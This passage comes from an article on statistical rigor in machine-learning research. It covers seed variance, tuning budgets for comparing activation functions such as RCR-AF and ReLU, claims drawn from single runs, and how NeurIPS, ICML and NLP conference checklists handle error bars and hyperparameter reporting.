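| Curve of expected best score | Which settings the search happened to draw | Luck in the final runs and the test images |
| Interval across seeds | Random choices during training | The test images and the search range |
| Paired test or bootstrap over images | Which images are in the test set | New seeds and the search range |
| Correction for several comparisons | The number of claims tested | Comparisons missing from the paper |

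### A budget for four activation functions

Comparing RCR-AF with ReLU, GELU and Swish would have taken about the same compute if all four had been tuned equally. At 28 GPU-hours per run, the original design and the equal-tuning design compare as follows:

| Design | Tuning runs | Other runs | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 values for the new function, three runs for each of three rivals | 46 | 9 | 1,540 |
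| Eight settings for each of four functions, then five fresh seeds for each | 32 | 20 | 1,456 |

The second design takes 61 days on one graphics card, three and a half days less than the first. With a seed spread of 0.4 points and a correction for three comparisons against ReLU, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain. That is more than enough to confirm a gain like the 2.14 points reported for RCR-AF, but not enough to confirm a half-point gain.

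Searching eight settings instead of 46 probably loses little. Eight values, each nearly double the last, cover the range from 1 to 100, and Yu and colleagues (2026) found that tuned functions did about equally well over a broad range of curvature. ReLU has no shape parameter, so its eight tries can go to weight decay and the learning rate. The smooth functions also need some variation in weight decay, which a random search can vary together with the shape parameter.

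Researchers can save time by tuning with a short PGD attack on the validation images and running AutoAttack only on the 20 final networks. Shortening the tuning runs is riskier, because it could favour a low weight decay, which speeds up early learning but reduces robustness later.

If the result is close, five more runs for each of the two best functions would take 280 GPU-hours in total. But the researchers have to decide in advance when they will add runs and adjust the significance test accordingly. If they keep adding seeds until the difference becomes significant, the false-positive rate will be far above 5%.

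### Models too expensive to retrain

Some models are too expensive to train five times. This is a good reason to report a single run, but a single run limits what the researchers can claim. As Bouthillier and colleagues point out, when the trained model is fixed, the test data is the only source of variation left to study. Researchers can then use a paired test over images, or error bars over prompts for a language model, to compare the trained models but not the training methods.

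A large enough gain between single runs can still support a claim about the method if researchers can take a plausible estimate of the standard deviation across seeds from other experiments. If that standard deviation is 0.4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.57 points, so a gain of 3 points would be more than five standard deviations. The estimate is the weak point of this argument, and it should come from the same training method and a similar model.

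Researchers can also repeat the experiment with smaller models. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) measures seed variance for language-model benchmarks, which gives developers some idea of how large a difference must be to exceed seed noise. But the size of a gain can change with the size of the model. Softplus gained 1.45 points over ReLU on a ResNet-18 under TRADES but nothing on a much larger network. If pretraining takes most of the compute, researchers can keep one pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, as Bouthillier and colleagues did for their language tasks. The result then applies only to that pretrained model.

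Running each method once on several data sets adds some evidence, but less than it may seem. If a method wins on all five data sets, the two-sided p-value from counting wins is 6%. With eight wins out of eight, it is 0.8%. Unequal tuning could produce the same pattern, so a consistent lead is persuasive only if the other methods were tuned as carefully as the new one.

### What conferences ask for

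NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. The 2026 version includes questions on whether authors report error bars or other information on statistical significance, and which source of variation the error bars cover. It also has questions on how they chose their hyperparameters and whether the project used more computing than the paper reports, for example in failed experiments. It has no question on whether the older methods used for comparison had the same tuning budget or whether the authors chose settings on the test data.

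Authors may answer "no" to the NeurIPS checklist's question about error bars if they give a good reason, such as that error bars would take too much computation. In general, a "no" is not grounds for rejection. NeurIPS tells authors that reviewers will consider the checklist as one factor, but it tells reviewers only to "feel free" to use it.

ICML's rules have varied, and its 2022 *Paper Writing Best Practices* come closest to what a sound comparison needs. They advise authors to report the number of runs, a measure of variation, how many values they tried for each hyperparameter and how they chose among them. The 2024 guidelines asked about error bars across seeds and how authors had chosen their hyperparameters. The 2026 author instructions encourage authors to submit code and say that reproducibility will count in decisions, but don't mention seeds or error bars.

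Evidence on compliance is patchy, and much of it is old. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported how many settings they tried, 10% the distribution of scores, and 8% the range they searched. Language-processing conferences later required authors to fill in a checklist, but *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) explains that authors only had to state whether their paper included each item.

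Checklists may still have some effect through reviewers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that NeurIPS 2019 papers with a "yes" on many of the questions had a higher acceptance rate. But careful authors may write better papers anyway, and only 34% of the reviewers' responses described the answers as useful for judging the submission. The question on error bars can also require very little. *SHARP* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, answers "no" and gives as its only justification that the tables contain none.

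Benjamin Recht, who led the work on new CIFAR-10 test images, thinks the rules have become too statistical. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) accepts the single question about error bars that NeurIPS asked in 2021, since it is useful to know whether a result is stable, but objects to the longer list that followed. Error bars indeed could not have revealed some of the largest problems in robustness research, such as a baseline that used the wrong weight decay, or a comparison in which one method stopped at its best epoch and another at its last. Asking how many settings the authors tried for each method, and which data they used to choose among them, would be more likely to expose such problems, and authors could answer without training another network.
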